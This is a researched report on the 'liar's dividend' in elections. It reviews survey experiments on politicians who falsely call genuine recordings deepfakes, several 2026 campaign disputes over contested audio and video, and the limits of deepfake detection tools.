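Adding more races wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Sponsors tend to spend most on close races, and a candidate who is behind may risk a deepfake that a clear favourite would avoid. If candidates who used AI lost more often, it might be because they were already losing. To isolate an ad's effect, a campaign would have to air it in randomly chosen television markets and compare the votes across many markets with and without it. Few campaigns that thought an ad was working would agree to withhold it from half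 the places where they needed votes.

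## How the liar's dividend works

A deepfake ad can hurt an innocent politician, while the liar's dividend helps a guilty one.

### The original argument

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term for the harm that comes from people refusing to believe something true. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) surveys the harms they expected from the technology, and nearly all the others come from people believing something false.

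A guilty person could make a deepfake, such as a video that seems to show him somewhere else at the time. Chesney and Citron thought this was risky, because someone with the right skills might expose it. He could also call a genuine recording of him a deepfake, which takes no skill and costs almost nothing.

Whether a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake depends on how easily the public thinks video can be faked. If people think it is hard, a clear recording usually settles the matter. Once they learn from journalists and teachers how convincing fakes can be, they have a reason to doubt every recording, and a guilty politician can appeal to that doubt. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Judges in California and Hawaii suggested public education as an alternative to restricting deepfakes, but by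 Chesney and Citron's reasoning it would also make real recordings easier to deny.

They also expected the dividend to build on existing distrust. "Fake news" had become a stock reply to damaging reports, and people tend to accept claims that suit them. In their worst case, voters stop expecting evidence to settle anything and believe whoever is most prominent, which favours authoritarian leaders.

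Experimental evidence supports part of this argument. People who had just seen obvious or disclosed fakes became more suspicious of genuine clips. But that suspicion doesn't necessarily help the politician in the clip. A voter might doubt the recording and still dislike the politician, or think the denial is another lie.

### Five experiments on false denials

Political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain from such denials. *The Liar's Dividend*, their article in the American Political Science Review, reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. They began considering the question in 2018, when Jordan Peele released a deepfake of Barack Obama, they write in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

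Each participant learned about a real scandal involving one of four politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. All four had made remarks, largely about race, gender or identity, that many people would find offensive. Most participants read the remarks, while 3,467 watched them on video. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active so that the study wouldn't influence a real election. They wrote the politicians' responses themselves and told participants so at the end.

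The researchers tested two kinds of false claim. One creates doubt about the facts, which they call "informational uncertainty". The politician says that the story is false and misleading, and that it's hard to know what's true these days. The researchers had in mind statements like that of Spain's foreign minister, who responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen fake photos. Such a claim can work by persuading people who want the truth that they can't find it, even if it convinces no one that the story is false.

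In the other kind, "oppositional rallying", the politician says his opponents are spreading a false story to damage him. This gives supporters a reason to stay loyal and someone else to be angry with. The researchers expected it to work best on members of the politician's own party, and doubt about the facts to work best on independents.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined these ratings into a single support score and compared it with the scores of people who had seen no response from the politician.

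### How much the claims gained

Among people who had read about the scandal, the claim that created doubt raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across four experiments, and the claim that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 58th. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either claim.

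The claims raised average support among the politician's own party, independents and the other party. But the detailed answers in *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* (2024) show that these averages combine two different changes. The table gives the answers of people who read about the scandal in one of the November 2022 experiments, which had the largest and most attentive sample.

| Participants | Response from the politician | Would support him | Strongly disagreed that they would |
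|---|---|---|---|
| His own party | None | 23% | 12% |
| | Creates doubt | 40% | 4% |
| | Blames opponents | 36% | 4% |
| Independents | None | 11% | 31% |
| | Creates doubt | 13% | 17% |
| | Blames opponents | 14% | 17% |
| Other party | None | 3% | 72% |
| | Creates doubt | 6% | 55% |
| | Blames opponents | 4% | 59% |

The claims led many more people in the politician's own party to say they would support him. Outside his party, they mostly turned strong opposition into milder opposition. A Republican who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" about supporting a Democrat raises average support but will still vote against him. So although average support rose broadly, the politician may gain votes mainly from his own party. That could still be enough to save him, because a candidate in a scandal usually needs to keep his own voters more than win over the other party's.

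These gains may be larger than a politician could expect in practice. Participants saw the denial almost immediately after the scandal, but voters may hear about a scandal for days before the politician responds. Opinions of a long-retired politician are also easier to change than those of a current one. On the other hand, a sitting senator has allies and friendly media to repeat his denial, whereas participants saw it only once.

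### Apologies and plain denials

Almost any reply might do better than silence, so in October 2021 the researchers compared replies with each other. They gave 2,996 people a written account of a scandal followed by an apology, a plain denial, or a claim that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, while the plain denial had no statistically significant advantage over the apology.

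The gap between the misinformation claim and the plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so mentioning misinformation may not be what makes a denial work. This comparison comes closest to testing what is new in Chesney and Citron's theory, because politicians denied true accusations long before deepfakes existed. If "that's fake" works no better than "I never said it", politicians may simply be getting the same benefit from lying that they always have.

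Schiff and colleagues accept that possibility but suggest that public awareness of misinformation may have made plain denials more effective too, because voters can suspect a fake without being prompted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since it has no comparable results from a time when few people worried about fake news.

### Belief, trust and fact-checks

The obvious way for a false denial to work is to make people doubt that the politician made the remarks, and this happened in one experiment. Among participants who saw no response, 44% believed that the politician "really said" the words, compared with 36% of those who saw the claim that created doubt and 35% of those who saw the one that blamed opponents. The claims had no significant effect on belief in three other experiments, which used a vaguer question about whether people believed "the story". The wording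 may explain the difference, because someone could take "the story" to mean the politician's account of a smear. But some participants may have rewarded the politician without changing their minds about what he had said, perhaps because they liked seeing him fight the media.

The researchers had expected the claims to reduce trust in the media as well, but trust was no lower after a claim than after silence. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 23% to 33% of participants who saw no claim trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. The survey also tested a single denial, which is very different from years of them. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a misinformation claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

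A fact-check seemed to cancel the dividend. In an April 2021 experiment, some participants read the claim that created doubt and then a statement attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The statement reported evidence that the politician had made the comments. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence. When the fact-check followed the claim, support was about the same as when the politician stayed silent.

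The gain of 0.08 was small enough that it might have been chance, so the fact-check had little to undo. The researchers also showed the fact-check to everyone in that group, immediately after the denial and with no reply from the politician. Voters have to come across a fact-check themselves, and few look for one. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked the links about spotting fake news that the researchers offered at the end.

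### Why video was harder to deny

Two of the experiments compared video with text by showing some participants clips of about ten seconds and giving others transcripts of the same clips. Participants who saw the video then heard the politician call it a deepfake.

In February 2021, neither creating doubt nor blaming opponents helped against video. In November 2022, creating doubt still didn't help, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations against video and 0.21 against text. With both kinds of claim pooled and the question about donations left out, the *Supporting Material* reports gains of 0.11 against video and 0.23 against text for that experiment. The gain against video is statistically significant, so by late 2022 the claims did help against video, though less than against text.

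The researchers suggest that the change may reflect greater awareness of deepfakes, which would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction. The share of people who knew nothing about deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the researchers also offer other explanations: the later experiment took place just after the 2022 midterms, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and it recruited participants from a different survey company.

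The wording of the politician's denials could also explain some of the gap between video and text. He could dismiss a written report just by saying it was false, but to dismiss the video he had to say that someone had made a deepfake of him, which is a bigger claim and harder to believe.

### Whether video still protects the truth

These experiments ended in November 2022, before the public could use video generators like Veo 3 and Sora 2. By 2026, viewers identified only about half of the fakes from the newest generators. A voter who knows this has less reason than a participant in 2021 had to reject a politician's claim that a video is fake.

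A newer experiment suggests that video no longer offers much protection against false claims of fakery. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state legislator slurring their words. The legislator was either Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democrat in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented response, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

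People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician as a better leader than people who read the apology did. On a seven-point scale, Phelan scored 4.4 after the claim and 3.0 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.1 and 3.0. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video had been manipulated, although both clips were genuine. As in the American experiments, the claim had no direct effect on trust in the media.

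The researchers argue that Schiff and colleagues were too quick to dismiss the danger to video. They note that participants in the American study found half the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have seen before. Hardly any German would have seen the videos of Phelan or Comey.

But the study compared the deepfake claim with an apology, which may make the claim look more effective than it is. Viewers might put a slurred speech down to tiredness or illness until the politician admits fault by apologising, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the deepfake claim raised them. The figures fit this explanation. The claim's total advantage over the apology was 1.22 points, and only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came through people's belief that the video was manipulated. Including a group that saw no response would have shown how much of the rest came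 from the apology.

The sample was also small and young. Most participants were students, and none could vote for either politician. The data are from early 2024, so even this test is older than the generators that campaigns used in 2026.

Experiments show that telling people a video is fake can change their minds about it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made participants much more likely to consider a clip fake and less likely to rely on it. But the clip really was a deepfake, and a warning from a researcher is more believable than one from the politician the clip embarrasses.

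Outside the laboratory, a denial can fail badly. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines replies to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Investigations found it authentic. Of 105 well-liked comments on his post, 91% expressed distrust of his statement and about 2% accepted it, though popular comments don't represent the public. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce three people talking over one another with inside jokes and local slang. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it becomes weaker as the tools improve.

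The finding that denials hardly work against video is therefore good evidence about 2021 but weaker evidence about 2026. Grohmann's experiment weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it, because it compared claiming a deepfake with apologizing, while the American studies compared it with staying silent. Audio needs a separate test because Schiff and colleagues did not study it, and it is cheaper to fake than video and gives a listener less to check.

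### A denial as evidence

A simple probability model shows why the same denial can persuade one voter and not another. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose a damaging clip appears and the politician says it is fake. The model calculates how likely it is that the clip is genuine, given that denial.

P(genuine | denial) = p·g / (p·g + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the voter's belief, before the denial, that the clip is genuine, g is the chance that a politician would deny a genuine clip, and f is the chance that a politician would deny a fake one. Nearly all politicians would deny a fake, so let f be 0.95. Suppose they deny genuine clips 30% of the time, so g is 0.3.

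Suppose a voter thinks 60% of 1,000 such clips are genuine, and politicians deny 180 of the 600 genuine clips and 380 of the 400 fakes. Of the 560 denials, 180 concern genuine clips, so the voter should think a denied clip has a 32% chance of being genuine. At the same denial rates, a voter who was 95% sure a clip was genuine should still be 86% sure after a denial.

| Belief before the denial (p) | After it, if politicians deny 30% of genuine clips | If they deny 60% | If they deny 95% |
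|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| 60% | 32% | 49% | 60% |

The denial lowers the confident voter's belief by 9 percentage points and the doubtful voter's by 28. This illustrates Chesney and Citron's argument. If publicity about deepfakes lowers p from 95% to 60%, the same denial reduces belief in the truth about three times as much, even if politicians are no more dishonest than before. This may also explain why denials worked better against text in 2021, if people were initially more certain about what they had seen than about what they had read.

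In the table, a denial loses its power as more politicians lie. When they deny genuine clips as often as fake ones, g equals f and a denial carries no information, so the voter should ignore it. Each false denial that voters find out about makes the next denial less useful. But ignoring the denial only returns the doubtful voter to 60%, and the politician still benefits from the doubts she started with.

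Voters in this model also learn from silence. If innocent politicians almost always deny fakes, one who says nothing looks guilty, and the voter who was 60% sure that the clip was genuine should become about 95% sure. This may be one reason claims of misinformation did so well compared with silence in the experiments.

Voters may not believe an innocent politician's denial. If James Talarico truthfully says that a deepfake of him is fake, a voter who was 95% sure it was genuine should still think it 86% likely to be real. Schiff and colleagues similarly warn that politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may find no "truth-teller's dividend".

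The model's main omission is partisanship, although its inputs can capture some of it. Suppose a supporter is 60% sure a clip of her senator is genuine and thinks he would deny a genuine clip only 10% of the time. After he denies it, she is 14% sure. An opponent who starts at 95% and thinks the senator would deny a genuine clip 90% of the time stays at 95%. The same denial can therefore move two voters further apart, even though both reason correctly from what they believe about him.

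But the model can't represent voters who start with the conclusion they want and then find reasons for it. Mohamed's study of Sudan suggests that many people do this. When a fake recording of the army chief circulated in 2024, 82% of 106 popular comments rejected the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave involved AI. Far more often, commenters defended the army or attacked the person who had shared the recording. Some thought the recording was genuine and defended what the general seemed to say. Most commenters were right to distrust the post, but the same habits would have led them to reject a genuine recording.

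The model also covers only what voters believe. A voter can be certain that her senator took a bribe and still prefer him to the other party's candidate. A denial gains him nothing with her because he already has her support. The model also leaves out other evidence, such as witnesses or a second recording from another angle, which could outweigh the denial.

### Whether dismissal or deception does more harm

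Stanford law professor Nate Persily told Axios in September 2026 that the main harm from AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, not that it will dupe people. He added that people who consume more artificial media may also care less about what is true. Persily (2025) argued in *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem*, an essay on the 2024 election, that panic over AI had done more damage to democracy than the AI imagery itself.

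In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan play down the threat from election deepfakes but list the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers. Without AI, a politician would find it much harder to disown a clear video of himself.

Fabricated videos do damage even when they fail to deceive, which is the case for worrying more about deception. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to admit guilt. Some had first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's influence on how guilty they thought the person was but didn't eliminate it, even among participants who said they believed the warning. The result supports Cailin O'Connor's concern that knowing a scene is fake doesn't cancel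 its effect.

Politicians' reputations seem vulnerable in the same way. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which deepfakes showed politicians voicing extreme or contradictory views, including a video of Nancy Pelosi about the Capitol riot. People who liked a politician rated them lower afterwards, while those who disliked the politician barely changed their already low ratings. Among American participants, a second viewing made the damage worse. Participants' political beliefs didn't shift.

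These findings count against Persily's ranking, because he compares the harm of dismissing real videos with the harm of believing fake ones and leaves out the harm to someone viewers know to be innocent. But the same effect may also limit the liar's dividend. If people hold a video against someone even when they believe it is fake, a guilty politician who convinces voters that a genuine recording is a deepfake should still lose some of their goodwill. This is an inference, since the experiments used only fabricated videos, but it would help explain why denials help politicians less against video than against text.

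One result from the warning experiments supports the views of Persily and of Chesney and Citron. Participants who read only a general notice that deepfakes exist were no more likely to think the video they watched was fake, but they judged the person in it less guilty. Their caution was justified because the confession in the video was fabricated. If people discount real confessions in the same way, publicity about deepfakes could protect guilty people even if viewers don't conclude that the evidence is fake.

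Which harm is greater also depends on how often each occurs. A campaign can make a deepfake of any opponent at any time, while a false denial requires a genuine, damaging recording, and those are much rarer. But such a recording may be the only proof of serious misconduct, and a denial that lets a corrupt official escape could harm the public more than dozens of deepfakes of candidates joking about farms.

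Sarah Kreps of Cornell describes how voters might come to dismiss real evidence without a politician's prompting. She told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may start assuming content is fake until proven otherwise. This assumption saves voters the effort of checking each clip, but it would also lead them to dismiss a genuine recording of their senator before he denied it.

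## Politicians who called genuine recordings fake

A politician exploits the liar's dividend by calling a recording fake while knowing that it is genuine. A limited search of news coverage found no clear case of this in the 2026 election cycle. It found two politicians who called damaging audio of themselves fake, but the reporting left open whether either recording was genuine. A search this small could easily have missed clear cases.

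Several other disputes resembled cases of politicians lying about genuine recordings. People can call genuine footage fake by mistake, candidates can complain truthfully about deepfakes, and voters can doubt genuine footage before any politician calls it fake.

| Recording | Response | How to sort it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of Jeremy Moss, a candidate for the US House in Michigan | He called it manipulated | Unresolved |
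| Audio of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles | She called it AI-generated | Unresolved |
| Phone call to a hospital about James Talarico | He denied the story, not the recording | Genuine call, misleadingly cut |
| Video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Democrats | A note on X called it fake | Genuine, doubted by onlookers |
| Synthetic voice of Nithya Raman | Her campaign filed ethics complaints | Fake, so a true complaint |
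| AI video seen by Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan | He took it for real | Fake, so an honest mistake |

### Jeremy Moss and the Israel clip

Moss, a Democratic state senator, called a viral clip about his support for Israel "manipulated and unsourced audio, with things I never did and never would say" in a post on X quoted in NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a 'Fabrication'*. He said its makers wanted to portray him as anti-American, and that the clip spread the lie that Jews are never fully loyal to their own countries. NOTUS could not establish where the clip came from or who first shared it.

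Two experts examined the audio but could not authenticate it, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. Neither ran a biometric match, which would have compared the voice with known recordings of Moss. ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software, said nobody had made the clip with its tool. That makes this popular tool a less likely source, but a forger could have used other software or edited real speech without AI.

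Moss called the clip "manipulated," which would be true if someone had cut and rearranged a real conversation, even if he had said the most damaging sentence in it. Reporters asked whether he denied making particular statements, including one that the whole purpose of his campaign was to ensure American support for Israel. His spokesperson declined an interview and did not answer the question.

Her silence is weak evidence against him. A candidate who never said any of it could easily deny each line, but campaign staff also avoid such questions because each answer repeats the accusation. A full denial would have helped voters more, because a longer recording or a witness could have contradicted it.

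### Karen Bass and the gardeners

The other unresolved case came a month after the election. On 3 December 2026 VeniceIntel, a social media page that covers local crime, posted 23 seconds of audio in which a voice resembling Bass's says Los Angeles "can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because more illegal immigrants will replace them. John Alle, founder of the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said multiple AI tools had verified it, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026).

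Bass replied the next day in a statement from her office: "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reproduces the statement. She called the remarks deeply offensive to her and asked people to verify the source of what they share. Her team also posted a warning on social media that did not describe the clip or where it came from.

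MyNewsLA calls the audio fake in its opening sentence, but the only support it reports is Bass's denial. Alle's opposing claim is no better supported, because it depends on unnamed AI tools, and such tools make mistakes.

The words conflict with everything Bass has said publicly about immigrants, which makes a forgery more likely. The conflict doesn't prove forgery, because a secret recording is usually newsworthy precisely when it contradicts what a politician says in public. Spencer Pratt's supporters had also already used AI against her, making synthetic videos of her as the Joker during the mayoral primary. That history gives voters a good reason to believe her denial, whether or not it is true.

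The clip starts in the middle of a sentence about University of California campuses. If it is genuine, someone probably has a longer recording and could release it. But a forger might also start mid-sentence to make the audio sound overheard. The reporting available the day after Bass's denial was not enough to tell whether the clip was genuine or forged.

### A genuine recording of a false story

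Three weeks before the election, a longer recording settled a dispute about Talarico. He had been away from the campaign trail from 30 September to 9 October, and his campaign said he had flu. On 11 October the right-wing influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second phone call in which a woman at the Lindner Center of Hope, a psychiatric hospital in Ohio, seems to confirm that Talarico was "just discharged this evening". Sortor presented the call as proof that the campaign's explanation was a lie.

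The hospital said the same day that it had never treated Talarico. He shared its statement and added, "I've never even been to Ohio," according to Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026). His campaign called the claim a lie "designed to promote a pathetic conspiracy theory". They all disputed the story without addressing the recording itself.

That was wise, because the call had taken place. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026) identifies the caller as Rhein Amacher, who says he worked on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Raw Story is a left-leaning site, and its article relies on reporting by Rolling Stone and the Texas outlet Current Revolt. Amacher had posed as a cousin named Tim and given the hospital an invented patient code. The full call lasted nearly seven minutes, and Sortor's clip came from the end.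 The hospital worker said she could find nobody named Talarico in the building or among the patients discharged in the past four days, then said ten seconds later that he had just been discharged.

Amacher said "this evening" meant 10 October. Talarico had met voters at a music festival in Austin the day before, and he attended a concert in Dallas that night. The clip was therefore a cheap fake, a real call that someone had cut in a way that misled people.

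If Talarico had called the audio AI-generated, many people would have believed him after a year of deepfakes with his face and voice. He would have been wrong about the recording, though innocent of what it suggested, and Amacher's admission would have exposed the error within a day or so. An innocent politician can make a false claim of fakery, perhaps sincerely, because AI is the first explanation that comes to mind for a recording that makes no sense. A researcher who counted every false claim of AI as a lie would group that politician with guilty ones.

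Commentators still raised the possibility that the audio was AI-generated. Saul (2026) published a podcast episode titled *Was the Talarico Audio AI?* on 15 October, three days after Raw Story's account of the call.

The episode also included an ordinary denial that failed. According to Current Revolt, Amacher said in a live audio chat that news outlets had turned the story down over legal concerns. He adamantly denied it, and Current Revolt published a recording of him. Raw Story still found the recording persuasive enough to treat the matter as closed.

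### True complaints, mistakes and stray doubts

Most politicians who complained about AI in 2026 seem to have been telling the truth. Raman's campaign filed ethics complaints against a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates, over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her. Seedorff (2026) reported this in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* for FOX 11 Los Angeles eight days before the vote. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* for Axios that candidates were also turning to lawyers by early October. One example was Rebecca Cooke's letter to Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin.

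When a politician calls a recording fake, a formal complaint is better evidence of honesty than a social media post, because a politician who knows the recording is genuine would usually not want officials to examine it. But a complaint isn't proof, since guilty people sometimes sue and then drop the case before anyone has to produce evidence.

A candidate who truthfully complains about a deepfake can also make voters doubt the real statements in it. Some of the words in the deepfakes of Talarico were his own, and he publicly explained what he had meant by them. A less scrupulous candidate could complain only about the synthetic face and let voters reject the real quotations too. This would work much like the liar's dividend, even though the candidate had said nothing false.

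Voters and commentators sometimes doubt genuine footage without a politician's encouragement. In September 2026 a community note on X, a correction written by users, said that a video of Mel Gibson criticising Bass and Governor Gavin Newsom was fake. The video was real and had first appeared online in the summer of 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) ran the original through six detection tools, all of which rated it real, and cited news coverage of Gibson's remarks.

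Newsom and Bass could benefit from that doubt without having said anything. Corrections can also be false alarms, and in this case a reader who followed the good advice to trust community notes to catch deepfakes would have been misled.

Politicians make honest mistakes about AI too. At a college Republican event in Michigan on 17 March, Mike Rogers boasted of his experience with AI and, seconds later, said a video had scared him. The video was AI-generated, according to Raw Story's *Uncovered audio catches GOP candidate falling for fake AI video at event* (2026), which cites audio obtained by the news site Heartland Signal. A politician who can mistake a fake video for a real one can also sincerely reject a genuine clip, especially one of an opponent, because he has no memory of the event to check it against.

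A politician who denies a recording of himself has less excuse, since he usually knows whether he said the words. But he may have forgotten an offhand remark from years ago, and a short clip can remove so much context that he doesn't recognise his own words.

### American denials before 2026

In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote on his social media platform that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd that met her plane near Detroit, and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had attended the rally, which took place four days before his post. Reporters were there, and other photographers and video crews recorded the same crowd.

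Trump's claim that a genuine photograph was fake fits the liar's dividend poorly, because the photograph didn't show him doing anything wrong. At most, the claim could make his opponent look less popular. Social media users were already spreading the theory, so he may have believed it. His election win three months later doesn't show that the claim helped him.

In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written racist and sexually explicit posts on a pornography site's message board more than a decade earlier, including one in which he called himself a "black NAZI". CNN had matched the account to him through a username, an email address and biographical details. Robinson said the words weren't his and that somebody had manufactured the story, and he spoke of a wealthy opponent spending a million dollars on AI to attack him.

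The suggestion that AI wrote the posts was weak, because they dated from long before software could write convincing ones. Robinson sued CNN over its report but dropped the suit early in 2025. The state party cited his denial in his defence, but several senior campaign staff quit within days of the report, and he lost by about 15 percentage points. He had been trailing in the polls before the report, so his defeat doesn't show how much support the denial saved. Experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest that written evidence like this should be easier to deny than video.

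In September 2025, Trump came closer to describing the liar's dividend as a plan. He said a video of someone dropping objects from an upper window of the White House was probably AI-generated, although his own staff had already told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance. He then remarked, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

Winsome Marketing argued on its company blog that Trump was undermining accountability in advance. His remark supports this, although he may have been half joking. The company also argued that experts usually confirm a recording too late to affect the news. The window video is a poor example of this, because the White House itself confirmed it before Trump's denial, leaving little for outside experts to do. The video was trivial and had little political effect. If a recording had shown a serious crime, his staff would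 have had a strong reason not to confirm it.

A similar argument came up in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, in which the plaintiffs relied on recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the safety of the cars' self-driving software. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for the recordings because Musk, like many famous people, is often the subject of deepfakes. The judge found this argument troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about what he had said. OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics* describes Musk's lawyers as arguing that the remarks were deepfaked, which is a stronger claim than Tesla's lawyers made.

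Voters, unlike courts, cannot make a politician answer questions under oath. Moss's spokesperson could decline to say which statements he denied. A witness who did the same in court would risk a penalty, and one who lied would risk prosecution for perjury. A vague denial like the one that failed in the Tesla case can therefore work in a campaign.

### Denials abroad

Politicians outside the United States have denied recordings when much more was at stake. Muharrem İnce withdrew from Turkey's presidential race in May 2023, three days before the vote, after an explicit video circulated. He said it was a deepfake and called it slander. Whether the video was real matters a great deal, because if it was fake, forgers drove an innocent candidate out of an election and his denial failed to protect him. Liberty Nation, an American opinion site, argues that it doesn't matter, because blaming AI lets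 a politician avoid accountability, but İnce left the race despite blaming AI.

Liberty Nation also describes how Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, questioned a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean in September 2025. He cited an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini that the video was probably AI-generated. Alle later used AI to vouch for a recording. Neither was an independent check, because in both cases a political opponent chose the tool and reported the result.

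These cases and the leaked recording that Mubarak Ardol denied in Sudan suggest that a denial often fails to end a scandal. But they are the cases that reporters noticed, which may be unusual.

### Why successful denials are hard to count

When a politician falsely calls a recording fake, the lie is confirmed only after someone proves the recording genuine. That proof usually also makes the denial less convincing, so lists of confirmed lies overrepresent the ones that failed.

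Suppose 20 politicians each call a genuine recording fake. Reporters prove ten of the recordings genuine, and two of those ten politicians survive politically. Nobody can authenticate the other ten recordings, and eight of those politicians survive. Half of the denials worked (10 ÷ 20), but a researcher who studied only the confirmed lies would conclude that one in five did (2 ÷ 10).

Reporters could refute Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd because thousands of people had been there. They can't resolve the disputes over the Moss and Bass recordings, each a short piece of audio of unknown origin with no known witness. People would be most likely to believe a denial of that kind of recording, whether the politician was lying or was the victim of a voice clone.

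The safest approach is for researchers to report unresolved denials separately and update them when new evidence appears, which may take months. Rogers's remarks in March, for instance, made news only in June. Treating all unresolved denials as lies would mean accusing people whom forgers had impersonated, while leaving them all out would miss every liar whose recording nobody could authenticate.

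Some recordings never reach the public. For example, a source might bring an editor audio of a senator discussing a bribe. If the senator's office says it is AI and the editor's experts can't rule that out, the newspaper could drop the story. The denial would then have worked without any voter hearing it or the recording. The source might also never come forward, expecting nobody to believe the audio.

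Editors do turn down recordings. Amacher said that outlets had passed on the hospital story over legal concerns, according to remarks that Current Revolt published. Their caution protected an innocent candidate from a false story, but it would also protect a guilty one whose recording was just as hard to verify.

The number of cases a search finds also depends on how hard people look. If a search has a 30% chance of finding any particular false denial, and there were three, it will miss all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). False denials are even harder to find in local races, where a candidate for a state legislature may dismiss a recording in a single Facebook comment, in a district with no newspaper to check it.

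The lack of a confirmed case may partly reflect how politicians chose to respond. Damaging recordings are rare, and a politician caught on one has safer replies than "that's AI". He can apologise, or he can say that the recording takes his words out of context, which is a matter of opinion and hard to disprove. Calling the recording fake is a factual claim, and a second recording or a witness could disprove it and cause another scandal.

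To get a better count, researchers could record every politician who calls a recording fake during a campaign, whether or not anyone believes the claim, and follow each case until someone establishes whether the recording is genuine. Newsrooms could add anonymous totals of the recordings they declined to publish because they couldn't authenticate them, though these totals would still leave out recordings whose sources never came forward.

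## How a recording can be shown to be genuine

When a politician calls a recording fake, reporters can run it through detection software, ask a chatbot about it, read any provenance data attached to the file, or investigate where it came from. The quick methods rarely settle a dispute by themselves.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | A file or a link | A score for how synthetic the clip looks | About a minute | Misses fakes from unfamiliar generators |
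| Chatbot | An image or video and a question | A written answer | Seconds | Can be confident and wrong |
| Provenance data | A file with its data intact | A signed record of its origin and edits | Seconds | Usually missing |
| Investigation | The clip, other footage, witnesses, the original file | A finding with reasons | A day to several months | Needs evidence that may not exist |

### Detection software

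A detector is a program that sorts clips into genuine and synthetic. Its developers train it on clips they know to be one or the other, and it adjusts its calculations until it can separate them. It may come to rely on faint patterns in the pixels, odd changes between frames, or lips that don't quite match the sound. It gives each new clip a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the threshold above which it reports a fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

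A detector's score reflects how closely a clip resembles the fakes in its training data, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the clip has a 90% chance of being fake. A new generator may leave different traces. Compression causes more errors because social media platforms shrink uploaded videos by discarding fine detail, which can include the traces a detector needs. It also adds blocky patterns, so a detector can mistake a genuine clip for a fake after people have copied it several times.

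TrueMedia.org, Oren Etzioni's nonprofit, offered a well-known detector during the 2024 election. Users pasted in a link, and the site combined the results of several detectors. TrueMedia itself claimed a baseline accuracy of about 90%, according to NewsNation, but AI generators were cruder then. The group analysed more than 60,000 items in under a year, according to its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025).

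TrueMedia's detection service closed in January 2025, partly because it cost so much to run, Etzioni said in GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*. When Georgetown University agreed to take over the technology, GeekWire reported that the service had depended on about 15 employees, volunteers and interns, who built six detection models and worked with outside AI companies. TrueMedia now offers a beta version on request, so voters can't simply paste in a link as they could in 2024.

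The University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-Meter is a free alternative. It runs an uploaded file through several detectors and typically returns results in under a minute (University at Buffalo, 2024). The university warns on its *DeepFake-o-meter* page that these detectors are research prototypes and may be inaccurate or inconsistent.

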